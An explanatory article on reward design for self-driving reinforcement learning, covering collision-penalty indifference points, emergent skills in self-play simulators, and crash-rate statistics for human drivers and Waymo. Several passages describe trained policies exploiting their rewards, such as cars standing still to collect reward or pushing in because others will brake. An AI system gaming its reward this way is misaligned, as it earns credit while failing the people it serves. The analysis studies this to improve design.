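|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a method of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policies unchanged |
| 2. Order of preference | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return |
| 3. Indifference point | Driving still beats parking at a crash rate that people would not accept |
| 4. Loopholes | The trained car behaves badly in a way that earns it more reward |
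| 5. Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that people care about |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the car learned well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending a drive |

A reward that fails one of the first four checks has a definite fault, while failing one of the others is only a reason to look more closely. For example, a reward can be redundant if it has separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, because both count damage to the car. But the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear, so a designer can't simply delete either one.

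Trial and error may help explain why the collision penalties were so low. Eight of the papers described how their rewards were designed, and in all eight the weights or terms were adjusted until the program learned to drive satisfactorily. A designer who starts with a severe penalty and gets a car that stays parked will naturally try a smaller one. The result may suit one learning algorithm in one simulator, but nobody has checked what level of risk it implies. Readers would have had difficulty checking, since only one of the ten papers completely described its reward and the rest of its set-up.

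### Applying the test to a 2026 reward

The surveyed rewards are six to nine years old, but the same arithmetic also applies to a recent one. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated drivers with a reward of +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They kept the reward simple to isolate the effect of adding a little human driving data.

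A parked car gets 0 and a crash gets −1, so this reward passes the check that most of the older ones failed. The indifference point is where

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 0

which gives p = 0.5. Driving and parking are worth the same when half the trips end in a crash. The scenes come from nine-second recordings of traffic, and at 50 km/h a car covers 125 metres in nine seconds. On a route of that length, the indifference point is 1.5 × 125, or about 190 metres per crash. That is stricter than the 2018 junction reward and looser than the 2019 crowd reward.

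The calculation ignores discounting. Cornelisse and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, which slightly raises the required success rate because a crash halfway through a trip comes sooner than an arrival and is discounted less. If an arrival takes four seconds and a crash happens after two, the car needs to succeed on about 55 percent of its trips.

A much larger penalty would bring this reward up to a human standard. With +1 for reaching the goal and −C for a crash, driving and staying parked score equally when the car averages (C + 0.5) × route length between crashes. By Knox and colleagues' figures, their drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash. For the indifference point to be that high on a 125-metre route, C would have to be about 16,000 instead of 1.

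The same test can be applied to benchmark scores. Under CARLA's driving score, a car that hits another vehicle and stops halfway along the route gets 50/1.7 = 29 points, while a parked car gets zero because it has completed none of the route. NAVSIM's original PDM score correctly ranks the parked car higher. A car that starts a scene at a standstill and stays there loses all its points for progress but can keep those for comfort and time to collision, for a score of 7/12, or 0.58. A car that hits a road user gets zero. Driving still has the higher average if the car gets full marks in more than 58 percent of such scenes, even if it hits someone in all the rest.

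### Does a large penalty prevent learning?

Designers have a reasonable argument for keeping the penalty low. An untrained car might crash every 100 metres. If it earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 1,000,000 per crash, it loses about 10 million points for each kilometre it drives and none by standing still. The program correctly learns that its current policy is too dangerous to use. But once the car stops moving, it gains no more driving experience, so it never improves enough for driving to score better than staying parked.

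Unlike a collision penalty alone, this reward gives a sufficiently safe driver a higher score than a parked car. But a car learning by trial and error may never become that safe.

One answer from Knox and colleagues is to start with a better policy, such as one trained to imitate people, and many researchers already do this. Li and colleagues call the difficulty of starting from scratch the *cold-start problem*. Their system, ZTRS, avoids it by calculating the reward for all 16,384 paths in every recorded scene in advance, so it can learn from good paths that an untrained policy would rarely try. Two training runs with this method scored 85.3 and 85.5, compared with 75.0 and 72.6 for a standard method that learned only from paths it had sampled. The approach is easiest to apply when the car chooses from a fixed list of paths, which most driving programs don't do.

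Knox and colleagues also suggest raising the penalty during training. The designer first decides what the true penalty should be, starts training with a small fraction of it, and increases it as the car improves. By the end, the car is learning from the true reward, so the smaller early penalties no longer affect which policies are best.

Another reason to raise the penalty is that a fixed low penalty has less effect as the car gets better. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 10 per crash, and covers 1,000 kilometres between crashes at 50 km/h. It earns 49.5 points an hour, but if it speeds up to 55 km/h and crashes every 200 kilometres, it earns 52.25. The reward favours the faster policy, although it crashes five times as often per kilometre. With a penalty of 100, the slower policy earns 45 points an hour and the faster one 27.5.

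Knox and colleagues didn't test either of their answers. They leave it to future work to show that a program can learn from a reward that passes their first three checks.

### Training signals and acceptable risk

The argument for a low penalty concerns how to train a car, whereas the indifference point measures how much crash risk would be worth taking under a given reward. A training signal works if the car ends up driving well, and a low penalty can achieve this because each crash avoided still raises the return. The cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained crashed on far fewer than half their trips. But a statement of how much risk is acceptable shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. In Knox and colleagues' terms, the true reward belongs to the task and should stay the same while the policy changes.

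Problems arise when one formula has to both define good driving and guide learning. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used reward shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward. Most of them also evaluated the trained cars by other measures instead of comparing returns. If such a car crashed often, a reader couldn't tell whether it had learned badly or had learned what the reward encouraged.

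Knox and colleagues suggest very rough limits for acceptable risk. American law allows 16-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving, so society presumably accepts a crash rate between that of 16-year-olds and that of drunk drivers. A designer could also try to put a monetary value on the journey and the crash. Either method should determine the true penalty and the standard for the finished car, but the training penalty can differ. Cornelisse and colleagues use the +1 and −1 only for training, and report the collision rate, the at-fault collision rate and the severity of impacts separately.

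## Does good driving emerge if a system only has to reach its goal without crashing?

A reward function that leaves out most driving skills can still produce many of them, because many are ways to avoid crashing. A simulated car that keeps hitting the vehicle ahead will learn to drop back without a rule about following distance. If every skill worked like this, designers could reward progress, penalize crashes and leave the rest to training.

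The developers of highway-env, a free driving simulator for research, take this approach. In the Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of the simulator's documentation, they explain that they don't want to specify every aspect of driving. Most of their simulated roads use the reward

R = a × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

where v is the car's speed, a and b are weights, and "collision" is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. They expect the car to keep a safe distance under this formula because the vehicle in front could brake at any time.

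Suppose a car follows a lorry at 25 metres per second. A gap of 10 metres puts it 0.4 seconds behind, and a gap of 50 metres puts it two seconds behind. It travels at the lorry's speed either way and earns the same reward for speed, so only the risk of a crash differs, and even a small b makes the longer gap better. The argument is weaker for skills that delay the car, such as waiting for a pedestrian, because the reduction in crash risk has to outweigh the delay.

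The highway-env page contains no experiment, but Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* by training simulated drivers to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. Seven social behaviours emerged, including obeying traffic signals and following lanes. It was crucial that the drivers perceived their surroundings imperfectly and that many of them shared a small space. This makes sense, because drivers with perfect information could avoid each other without rules, and on an empty road there are no other cars to collide with.

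### GIGAFLOW

The best-known evidence comes from *self-play*, in which a policy trains in simulated traffic where the other road users are copies of itself. The traffic therefore improves as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple for self-play on a very large scale. One training run covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Up to 150 road users start at random places on a map and drive to random destinations, and the policy never sees any human driving.

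Skills appeared in stages. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward and avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, or 90 million kilometres of driving, every car merged, although the reward included no term for merging.

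But the reward contained much more than a goal and a collision penalty:

| Term | What it does | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 |
| Collision | Penalizes hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Road edge | Penalizes leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | Penalizes crossing the stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
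| Comfort | Penalizes hard acceleration, hard cornering and jerk | 0 to 0.1 per step for each limit exceeded |
| Lane direction | Penalizes driving against the traffic | Up to 0.025 per second, and more at speed |
| Lane position | Penalizes distance from a preferred position in the lane | Up to 0.0075 per metre per second |
| Speed | Rewards moving along the lane at over 2.5 metres per second | 0.0025 per second |
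| Reversing | Penalizes driving backwards | Up to 0.0075 per second |
| Time | Penalizes time spent moving | 0.000025 per second |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call GIGAFLOW's reward minimalistic, and it is simple relative to what the cars learned to do. It has no term for overtaking, giving way or leaving a gap. But several of its terms reward particular ways of driving, so GIGAFLOW doesn't show that a goal and a collision penalty are enough to produce good driving.

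Where the table gives a range, the simulator picks a random weight for each driver at the start of each drive. The policy receives the weights of the car it is controlling, but not those of other cars. Some drivers are therefore cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No driver can tell in advance how another will behave. In the simulator, up to 5 percent of drivers are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason. The aim was to produce a defensive driver that stays safe without relying on others to cooperate.

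The most cautious drivers lose 4 points for a crash at 10 metres per second, as many as they earn by reaching four waypoints. That penalty is far too lenient as a statement of acceptable risk, but it worked for training. In a long test, the trained cars averaged over 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers.

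The comparison favours GIGAFLOW in several ways. All 50 road users in each test world were copies of the policy with the same cautious weights, and the test left out the erratic traffic lights used in training. The cars made decisions about 15 times a second instead of about three, and perceived vehicles as 10 centimetres larger on each side than they were. Every road user was at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so none was the size of a pedestrian or cyclist. On the other hand, the test counted any contact, whereas human drivers don't report every scrape to the police.

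Tests in simulators built by others are better evidence of how the GIGAFLOW car handles unfamiliar traffic. Waymax, one such simulator, starts its scenes from recordings of real streets and controls the other vehicles with simple rules. The car had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of them to be avoidable and the car's fault. They attributed the rest to faults of the benchmark, such as other vehicles swerving into the car or scenes that began with it touching a pedestrian. In nuPlan, another benchmark built from recordings, the car had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, all of which they judged to be unavoidable or caused by others. They were judging their own system, so it is reassuring that they published videos of these collisions.

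All of this was done in simulation, and the policy was given the positions of other vehicles directly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to camera images. They first trained a teacher much as GIGAFLOW does, with a similar mixture of rewards. They then trained a second network to copy the teacher from simple pictures in which every vehicle is a box, and adapted its vision to real images. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the second network scored 38.5 out of 100, slightly above the 38.1 of the best comparable system trained on human driving. The skills carried over, but the network completed only half of the average route, so the benchmark is far from solved.

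### Rewarding route completion

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, came closer to testing the simple version of the argument. Their reward for each step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step, so the car can earn up to 100 points over a whole drive. Each p is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or another major infraction ends the drive. T is a further penalty of 1 point for colliding or running a red light, and 0 for everything else.

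This reward has no indifference point, in Knox and colleagues' terms. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car gets none. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the crash penalty T small so that an untrained car isn't discouraged from setting off. They rely on the points it loses for the unfinished half of the route to teach it not to crash.

The prospect of losing future reward deters crashes only while the car has reward left to earn. In nuPlan, every drive lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and once it has finished, it would have no reason to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a small bonus for every moment the car survives.

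They compared their reward with that of Roach, a popular earlier system for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up terms for the right speed, position and direction, which a set of hand-written rules calculates at every step. The result depended on the size of the batches, which is the number of recorded steps that the program uses for each adjustment to the policy. Measured by CARLA's driving score, the averages over five training runs were:

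| Reward | Batches of 256 steps | Batches of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, the cars trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, because a stationary car could collect reward for its position and direction. The CaRL reward gives no reward for standing still, but it did worse than Roach's with small batches. This fits the usual reason for using detailed rewards, that they give a program more to learn from.

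Large batches let Jaeger and colleagues split training across eight graphics processors in one machine and run it for 300 million steps, 30 times as many as earlier work. The score rose to 64, against 22 for Roach and 7 for Think2Drive, another learned system. CaRL collided with other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. Much of that lead comes from the extra training, though. The fairest comparison of the rewards themselves, using the batch size that suited each one, gives scores of 38 against 34, and scores varied by several points between training runs.

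A planner with hand-written rules for each type of hazard scored 73. It had the unfair advantage of knowing in advance which hazard was coming, but it also drove more slowly and had fewer collisions. In nuPlan, a rule-based planner without such information still narrowly beat CaRL, 92.1 to 90.6, in traffic that reacts to the car. A good score in CARLA also doesn't guarantee a comfortable ride. Jaeger and colleagues had no human reference values for comfort there, so they set wide limits and warn that the result might be uncomfortable in a real car.

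### Traffic rules in Tartu

These scores don't show in detail which rules of the road a car has learned. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) examined this directly in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They work at the University of Tartu in Estonia and hope eventually to run a car on the city's streets, so they trained their policies on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each simulated scene covered a 200-metre square with 32 vehicles that the policy could control, others standing by the road, and pedestrians who crossed along fixed paths.

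The reward follows GIGAFLOW's, again with mostly random weights:

- 0.25 points for each waypoint
- a penalty of C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, with C between 0 and 1
- a penalty of the same form for hitting the edge of the road
- a penalty of up to 1 point for crossing a stop line on red
- a penalty of up to 0.01 points per step for accelerating, braking or cornering too hard
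- small rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, pointing along it and moving

No term covers giving way to vehicles or pedestrians. The map includes the lines where drivers from a side road must stop if necessary. The policy received these lines as input but was not penalized for crossing them.

The car learned to choose the correct lane for a turn almost every time. In 127 of the 128 tests where it started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes before turning. It often moved over only one to three seconds before a left turn, but usually did so almost at once for a right turn. The reward may have helped, because the waypoints followed legal connections between lanes.

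Respect for priority at junctions did not emerge. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59 percent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way despite having priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines and repeated the tests, the outcome changed in only one scene, so they found no evidence that the policy used the lines. It had learned to settle who goes first, apparently from the two cars' positions and speeds.

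The policy was inconsistent at pedestrian crossings. It stopped in 39 percent of the 64 scenes where someone was waiting at the kerb. When the pedestrian was walking across, it stopped in 14 percent of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 percent, and cut across in front in 15 percent. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85 percent. Passing behind avoids a collision as well as stopping does and saves time, so the reward does not favour stopping, even though the pedestrian might prefer it.

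The same pattern appeared at stop signs in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62 percent, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24 percent, it stopped for someone, but before or after the line, and in 14 percent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The law requires a stop even when nobody is coming, but the policy treated stopping as a way to avoid other cars, as the argument from emergence predicts.

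These policies were much weaker than GIGAFLOW's. The better one had a tenth as many parameters, trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, and scored between 17 and 29 on three sets of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. Some of the missing skills might therefore appear with more training. For example, GIGAFLOW's cars committed hardly any stop-sign violations, but the reason is unclear because, as Sisask and colleagues point out, its published description is inconsistent about whether the reward penalized them. They think larger models would help, but they also plan to use explicit guidance because they have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car yielded properly at a line.

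### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. One policy learned purely from self-play, with their reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a crash or leaving the road. Others had exactly the same reward, plus a small amount of recorded human driving. The method has four steps:

1. Take 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes in total, of a human driving one of Waymo's cars. For every tenth of a second, work out which action in the simulator would reproduce the driver's movement.
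2. Train a network to predict the human's action from the situation. This network, the *anchor*, gives a probability to each possible action. Then freeze it.
3. Train a new policy from scratch by self-play, for 20 billion steps or about 63 years of driving. The policy controls every road user.
4. During this training, add a penalty whenever the policy's probabilities differ from the anchor's in the situations that the policy gets into.

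The quantity to minimize in training is

L = L_RL + λ × E[ Σ τ(a) log( τ(a) / π(a) ) ]

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, τ(a) is the anchor's probability for action a, and π(a) is the policy's. The sum runs over all actions, and E averages it over the situations the policy encounters. The sum is zero when the policy and anchor agree, and large when the policy almost never does something the anchor does often. The weight λ is 0.075, so the policy can still depart from the anchor when doing so earns enough reward.

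It needs to, because the anchor is a poor driver. After training on 30 minutes of data, it reached its goal without a crash or leaving the road in only 37 percent of test scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the finished policies on 10,000 new scenes. In most of these tests one car followed the policy while everyone else repeated their recorded movements:

| Percentage of drives | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving | With 3 hours |
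|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Any collision | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Left the road | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Reached the goal with neither | 96.7 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| Collision when all cars follow the policy | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The human data cut at-fault collisions by about two-thirds, but the cars left the road more often, so the share of fully successful drives hardly changed. More data didn't keep helping either, since 30 hours gave an at-fault collision rate of 0.8 percent, while a large model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of recordings had a rate of 1.6 percent.

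The crashes also became less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact would change the car's velocity, which is a good predictor of injury. With self-play alone, 23.3 percent of at-fault collisions changed it by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0 percent after adding human data. These percentages may be inexact, because the paper's average for self-play alone, 2.1 metres per second, is too low to fit them. But the worst impact also halved, from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

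Adding human data changed the cars' pace most. With self-play alone, cars completed a drive in 3.8 seconds on average, and with human data they took 6.4 seconds. The self-play car was typically 13.3 metres from where the recorded human was at the same moment, measured along the direction of travel, mostly because it drove very fast. It was only 2.4 metres off sideways. Human data reduced these gaps to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

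Cornelisse and colleagues also saw in their videos that the cars trained with human data kept longer following distances, cut in less and gave way more at junctions. They give no measurements of following distance, so this is weaker evidence, but it still counts somewhat against the highway-env argument, which uses following distance as its example. A collision penalty encourages some gap, but in self-play the car ahead is a copy of the same system and rarely brakes for no reason, so a short gap may be safe enough.

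### Conventions, cooperation and hurry

Skills emerge from self-play when every way of avoiding a crash requires them. Other skills depend on a *convention*, a choice that works only if everyone makes the same one. Two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A collision penalty discourages mixing the two conventions but gives both the same score. Raising the penalty makes drivers hold to their convention more firmly, but it doesn't make them more likely to choose the local one.

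*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) describes an experiment with ten simulated drivers on a grid. They earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Drivers did badly when moved from one kind of group to the other. Showing the program 20 examples of the other group's behavior, two for each driver, was enough to guide its training to that group's convention.

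This helps explain why 30 minutes of human driving can help so much. Self-play is good at teaching a car to drive, so the human data only has to show which of many workable styles people use. GIGAFLOW and the Tartu study determined the side of the road by rewarding cars for following the direction of the lane. The Tartu study had no such reward for priority at stop lines, and the result there was close to chance.

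Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious the problem is. *SPACeR* (2025), which also anchors self-play to a model of human driving, counts divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports more encouraging results, as its policies kept their advantage when paired with others trained from different random starting points and when driving among replayed human drivers, who couldn't react to them. But this method steers self-play towards human-like driving too, so the result is weaker evidence about self-play alone. The usual measures can also hide the problem. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) counts a scene as solved if every car reaches its goal within about nine seconds, stays on the road and hits nothing. Cars could meet that standard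 using conventions that no human shares.

A car can also leave the avoiding to others. Suppose it reaches a junction with its goal just beyond, under the reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, waiting three seconds reduces the value of the goal to 0.74. If the other driver gives way with probability q, pushing in is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

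which is more than 0.74 when q is above 0.87. In self-play the other driver is a copy that also loses a point in a crash, so it will often brake. A policy can therefore learn to push in and have very few collisions, as long as it stays among its own kind.

The Tartu study contains direct evidence of this dependence. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1, who were penalized little for crashing, were involved in 49 percent of collisions between vehicles, though such drivers appear in only 19 percent of pairs if the weights are independent. The other driver's weight made little difference, probably because one careful driver has a limited ability to prevent a crash. In CARLA, the trained car sometimes pulled out to pass while another vehicle was coming. Both braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way.

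Cornelisse and colleagues found a similar difference in 200 especially difficult scenes. When the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving and couldn't brake for the car, the at-fault rate was 4.9 percent with self-play alone and 2.6 percent with 30 minutes of human data added. When the other vehicles were simulated drivers that brake for a vehicle ahead, the rates were 3.8 and 2.8 percent. Some of the apparent benefit of human data therefore depends on whether other traffic can brake for the car.

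Training for longer may not remove the dependence. *CounterPlay* (2026) started from a policy trained through 100 billion steps of self-play with varied reward weights, as in GIGAFLOW. In unfamiliar traffic, the policy still failed to yield properly in some scenes and hesitated until time ran out in others. Further ordinary training gave limited gains. The policy improved more when *CounterPlay* went back to a point before each failure, searched for a different style of driving that would have avoided it, and trained the policy on that.

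Finally, discounting encourages hurry even if the reward has no term for speed. Jaeger and colleagues left speed out of their reward because the discount factor already creates some urgency. In the experiment with human data, reaching the goal after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.99³⁸ = 0.68 points, and reaching it after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.53. If crashes happen halfway through the faster drive, it still has the higher return with as much as ten percentage points more crash risk. People mostly want to arrive on time, as Cornelisse and colleagues note, and gain little from arriving as early as physically possible.

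The strength of the effect depends on the discount factor, which readers could easily overlook. With Cornelisse and colleagues' values, a delay of ten seconds removes 63 percent of the value of a goal. GIGAFLOW uses a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, so the same delay removes only 3 percent. Even so, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to ten seconds. Waiting at a one-minute light would have reduced the value of a 1-point goal by 0.18 points, so a driver with a red-light penalty of 0.1 would have done better to run the light if the way was clear. The researchers report that the trained cars still waited at longer lights in other simulators.

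### Which skills emerged

The table covers skills that had little or no direct reward. It leaves out stopping at red lights, for instance, which both GIGAFLOW and the Tartu study rewarded separately.

| Skill | Did it emerge? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merging at a blocked lane | Yes | Every car got through after 90 million km of training (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues) |
| Turning from the correct lane | Yes | 127 of 128 tests, though often at the last moment (Sisask and colleagues) |
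| Settling who goes first at a junction | Yes | No collisions in 63 tests (Sisask and colleagues) |
| Keeping to one side of the road | Partly | Each group agreed on a side, but different groups chose different sides (*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*) |
| Avoiding people who don't make room | Partly | At-fault collisions in 2.1% of drives, against 0.6 to 0.7% with a little human data (Cornelisse and colleagues) |
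| Keeping a safe following distance | Partly | Longer gaps in videos after adding human data, with no measurements (Cornelisse and colleagues) |
| Yielding to pedestrians | Partly | Stopped for 39% of those waiting, and cut in front of 15% of those crossing (Sisask and colleagues) |
| Giving priority to the main road | No | The car on the main road gave way in 59% of tests (Sisask and colleagues) |
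| Stopping at a stop sign on an empty road | No | In 62% of violations there was nobody to give way to (Sisask and colleagues) |
| Driving at an unhurried pace | No | Drives took 3.8 seconds, against 6.4 with human data (Cornelisse and colleagues) |

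## How much does a crash record reveal about how well someone drives?

Researchers can run a simulated driver through thousands of scenes and count its crashes, but a human driver rarely has even one crash in a year or two on the road.

### One driver's record

About 10.9 million American drivers had a police-reported crash in 2024, according to official estimates that the National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, publishes alongside its own. The country had 241 million licensed drivers, so the average was about 0.045 crashes per driver per year. The usual model for rare events like these is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that they occur independently and at a steady rate. If a driver averages λ crashes a year, then

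P(no crash in t years) = e^(−λt)

The table compares an average driver with one who crashes twice as often:

| Years of driving | Average driver has no crash | Driver with twice the rate has no crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 63.5% | 40.3% |
| 50 | 10.3% | 1.1% |

Suppose an insurer knows that a customer is one of these two drivers and considers both equally likely. One clean year raises the probability that the customer is the average driver from 50 to 51 percent, and ten clean years raise it to 61 percent. It takes 65 clean years to reach 95 percent. A crash is stronger evidence than a clean year, but a year with one crash still leaves a 34 percent chance that the customer is the average driver.

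Official records are also incomplete. The council's own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is 23.3 million drivers, more than twice the police figure.

### Predicting crashes from earlier crashes

If some people drive worse than others year after year, those who crashed in one period should crash more in the next. Traffic psychologists, among them Anders af Wåhlberg, have looked for this pattern in bus drivers. *Bus driver accident record* reports that drivers' crash counts in different periods correlate only weakly when the periods are short, and more strongly when they are longer. *Bus accident record* found that the correlation rose in a nearly straight line with the average number of crashes per driver. It concludes that drivers' records are quite stable, and that earlier studies found low correlations because they followed low-risk drivers for short periods.

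The Poisson model predicts the same thing. If each driver's underlying rate never changes, the correlation between two periods of equal length is

correlation = V / (V + m)

where m is the average number of crashes per driver in a period, and V is the variance in the number that different drivers should expect. Suppose half of all drivers have the average rate from the table and the other half have twice that rate. The correlation between one year and the next is then only 0.008, although nobody's driving has changed at all. For ten-year periods it is 0.07. A weak correlation is therefore what one would expect even if some people are consistently worse drivers, because chance accounts for nearly all the variation in small counts.

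In a random sample of over 200,000 drivers, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2020) found that traffic citations predict future crashes better than past crashes do. One likely reason is that a driver can run many red lights for each one that ends in a crash. Researchers study near misses for the same reason.

### From one driver to a fleet

A fleet of self-driving cars can build up a long record quickly because all of its cars run much the same software, so their combined miles can be treated as one driver's.

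Even a fleet with no crashes doesn't have a crash rate of zero. At a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 percent when λn = ln 20, which is very nearly 3. So after n miles with no events, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below

λ = 3/n

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, used this reasoning to ask how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, which appears in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), the figure would be about 252 million. (NHTSA is the federal road-safety agency.)

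A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs far more miles. With x deaths on record, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that many deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a fleet would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover that distance. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

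"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers can't establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before they put them on sale. But more common events take far fewer miles to measure than rare ones. Showing a 20 percent improvement in the rate of reported crashes takes 65 million miles, and showing a larger improvement takes fewer.

Waymo had passed 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It still doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. In three of its five areas it had no crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone, so the 3/n rule applies there:

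| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the same clean record is convincing evidence that the fleet is safer than local human drivers. The evidence is just sufficient in Austin and inconclusive in Atlanta, where a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of going that far without such a crash.

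### Waymo's crash rates in 2026

Two comparisons of Waymo with human drivers appeared or were updated in 2026. Waymo published one on a web page that uses methods from a peer-reviewed paper by its staff, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The other is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Both leave out motorways.

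| Type of crash | Analysis | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth reporting to police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75) |
| Any injury | IIHS | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89) |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85) |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99) |

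The IIHS figures cover 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles in the same four urban areas. Waymo's figures cover all 271 million miles. The intervals in the last three rows are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly. The interval for serious crashes is wide because Waymo had only three. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

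The two analyses agree closely on injuries, although their human rates differ by a factor of 2.5. Waymo raises its human injury rate to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of the total. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be riskier. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 percent.

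Companies had to report almost any contact involving their driverless cars, whereas human drivers seldom report minor ones. To account for this, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions and counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They counted 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample. Including all 372 would have given a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06, so Waymo's apparent safety in this comparison depends on excluding minor contacts. The exclusion seems right, but it relies on the judgement of three people reading accounts that the companies wrote.

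Another easy mistake is to compare a fleet's crash rate with the national number of crashes per mile. A fleet counts every crash that one of its cars has, so the fair comparison is the number of vehicles in crashes per mile. A typical crash involves nearly two vehicles, so Americans have about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 vehicles in crashes. The figure of 829,000 kilometres per crash that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used to judge GIGAFLOW appears to count crashes. Counting vehicles instead gives about 485,000 kilometres.

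### Criticisms and replies

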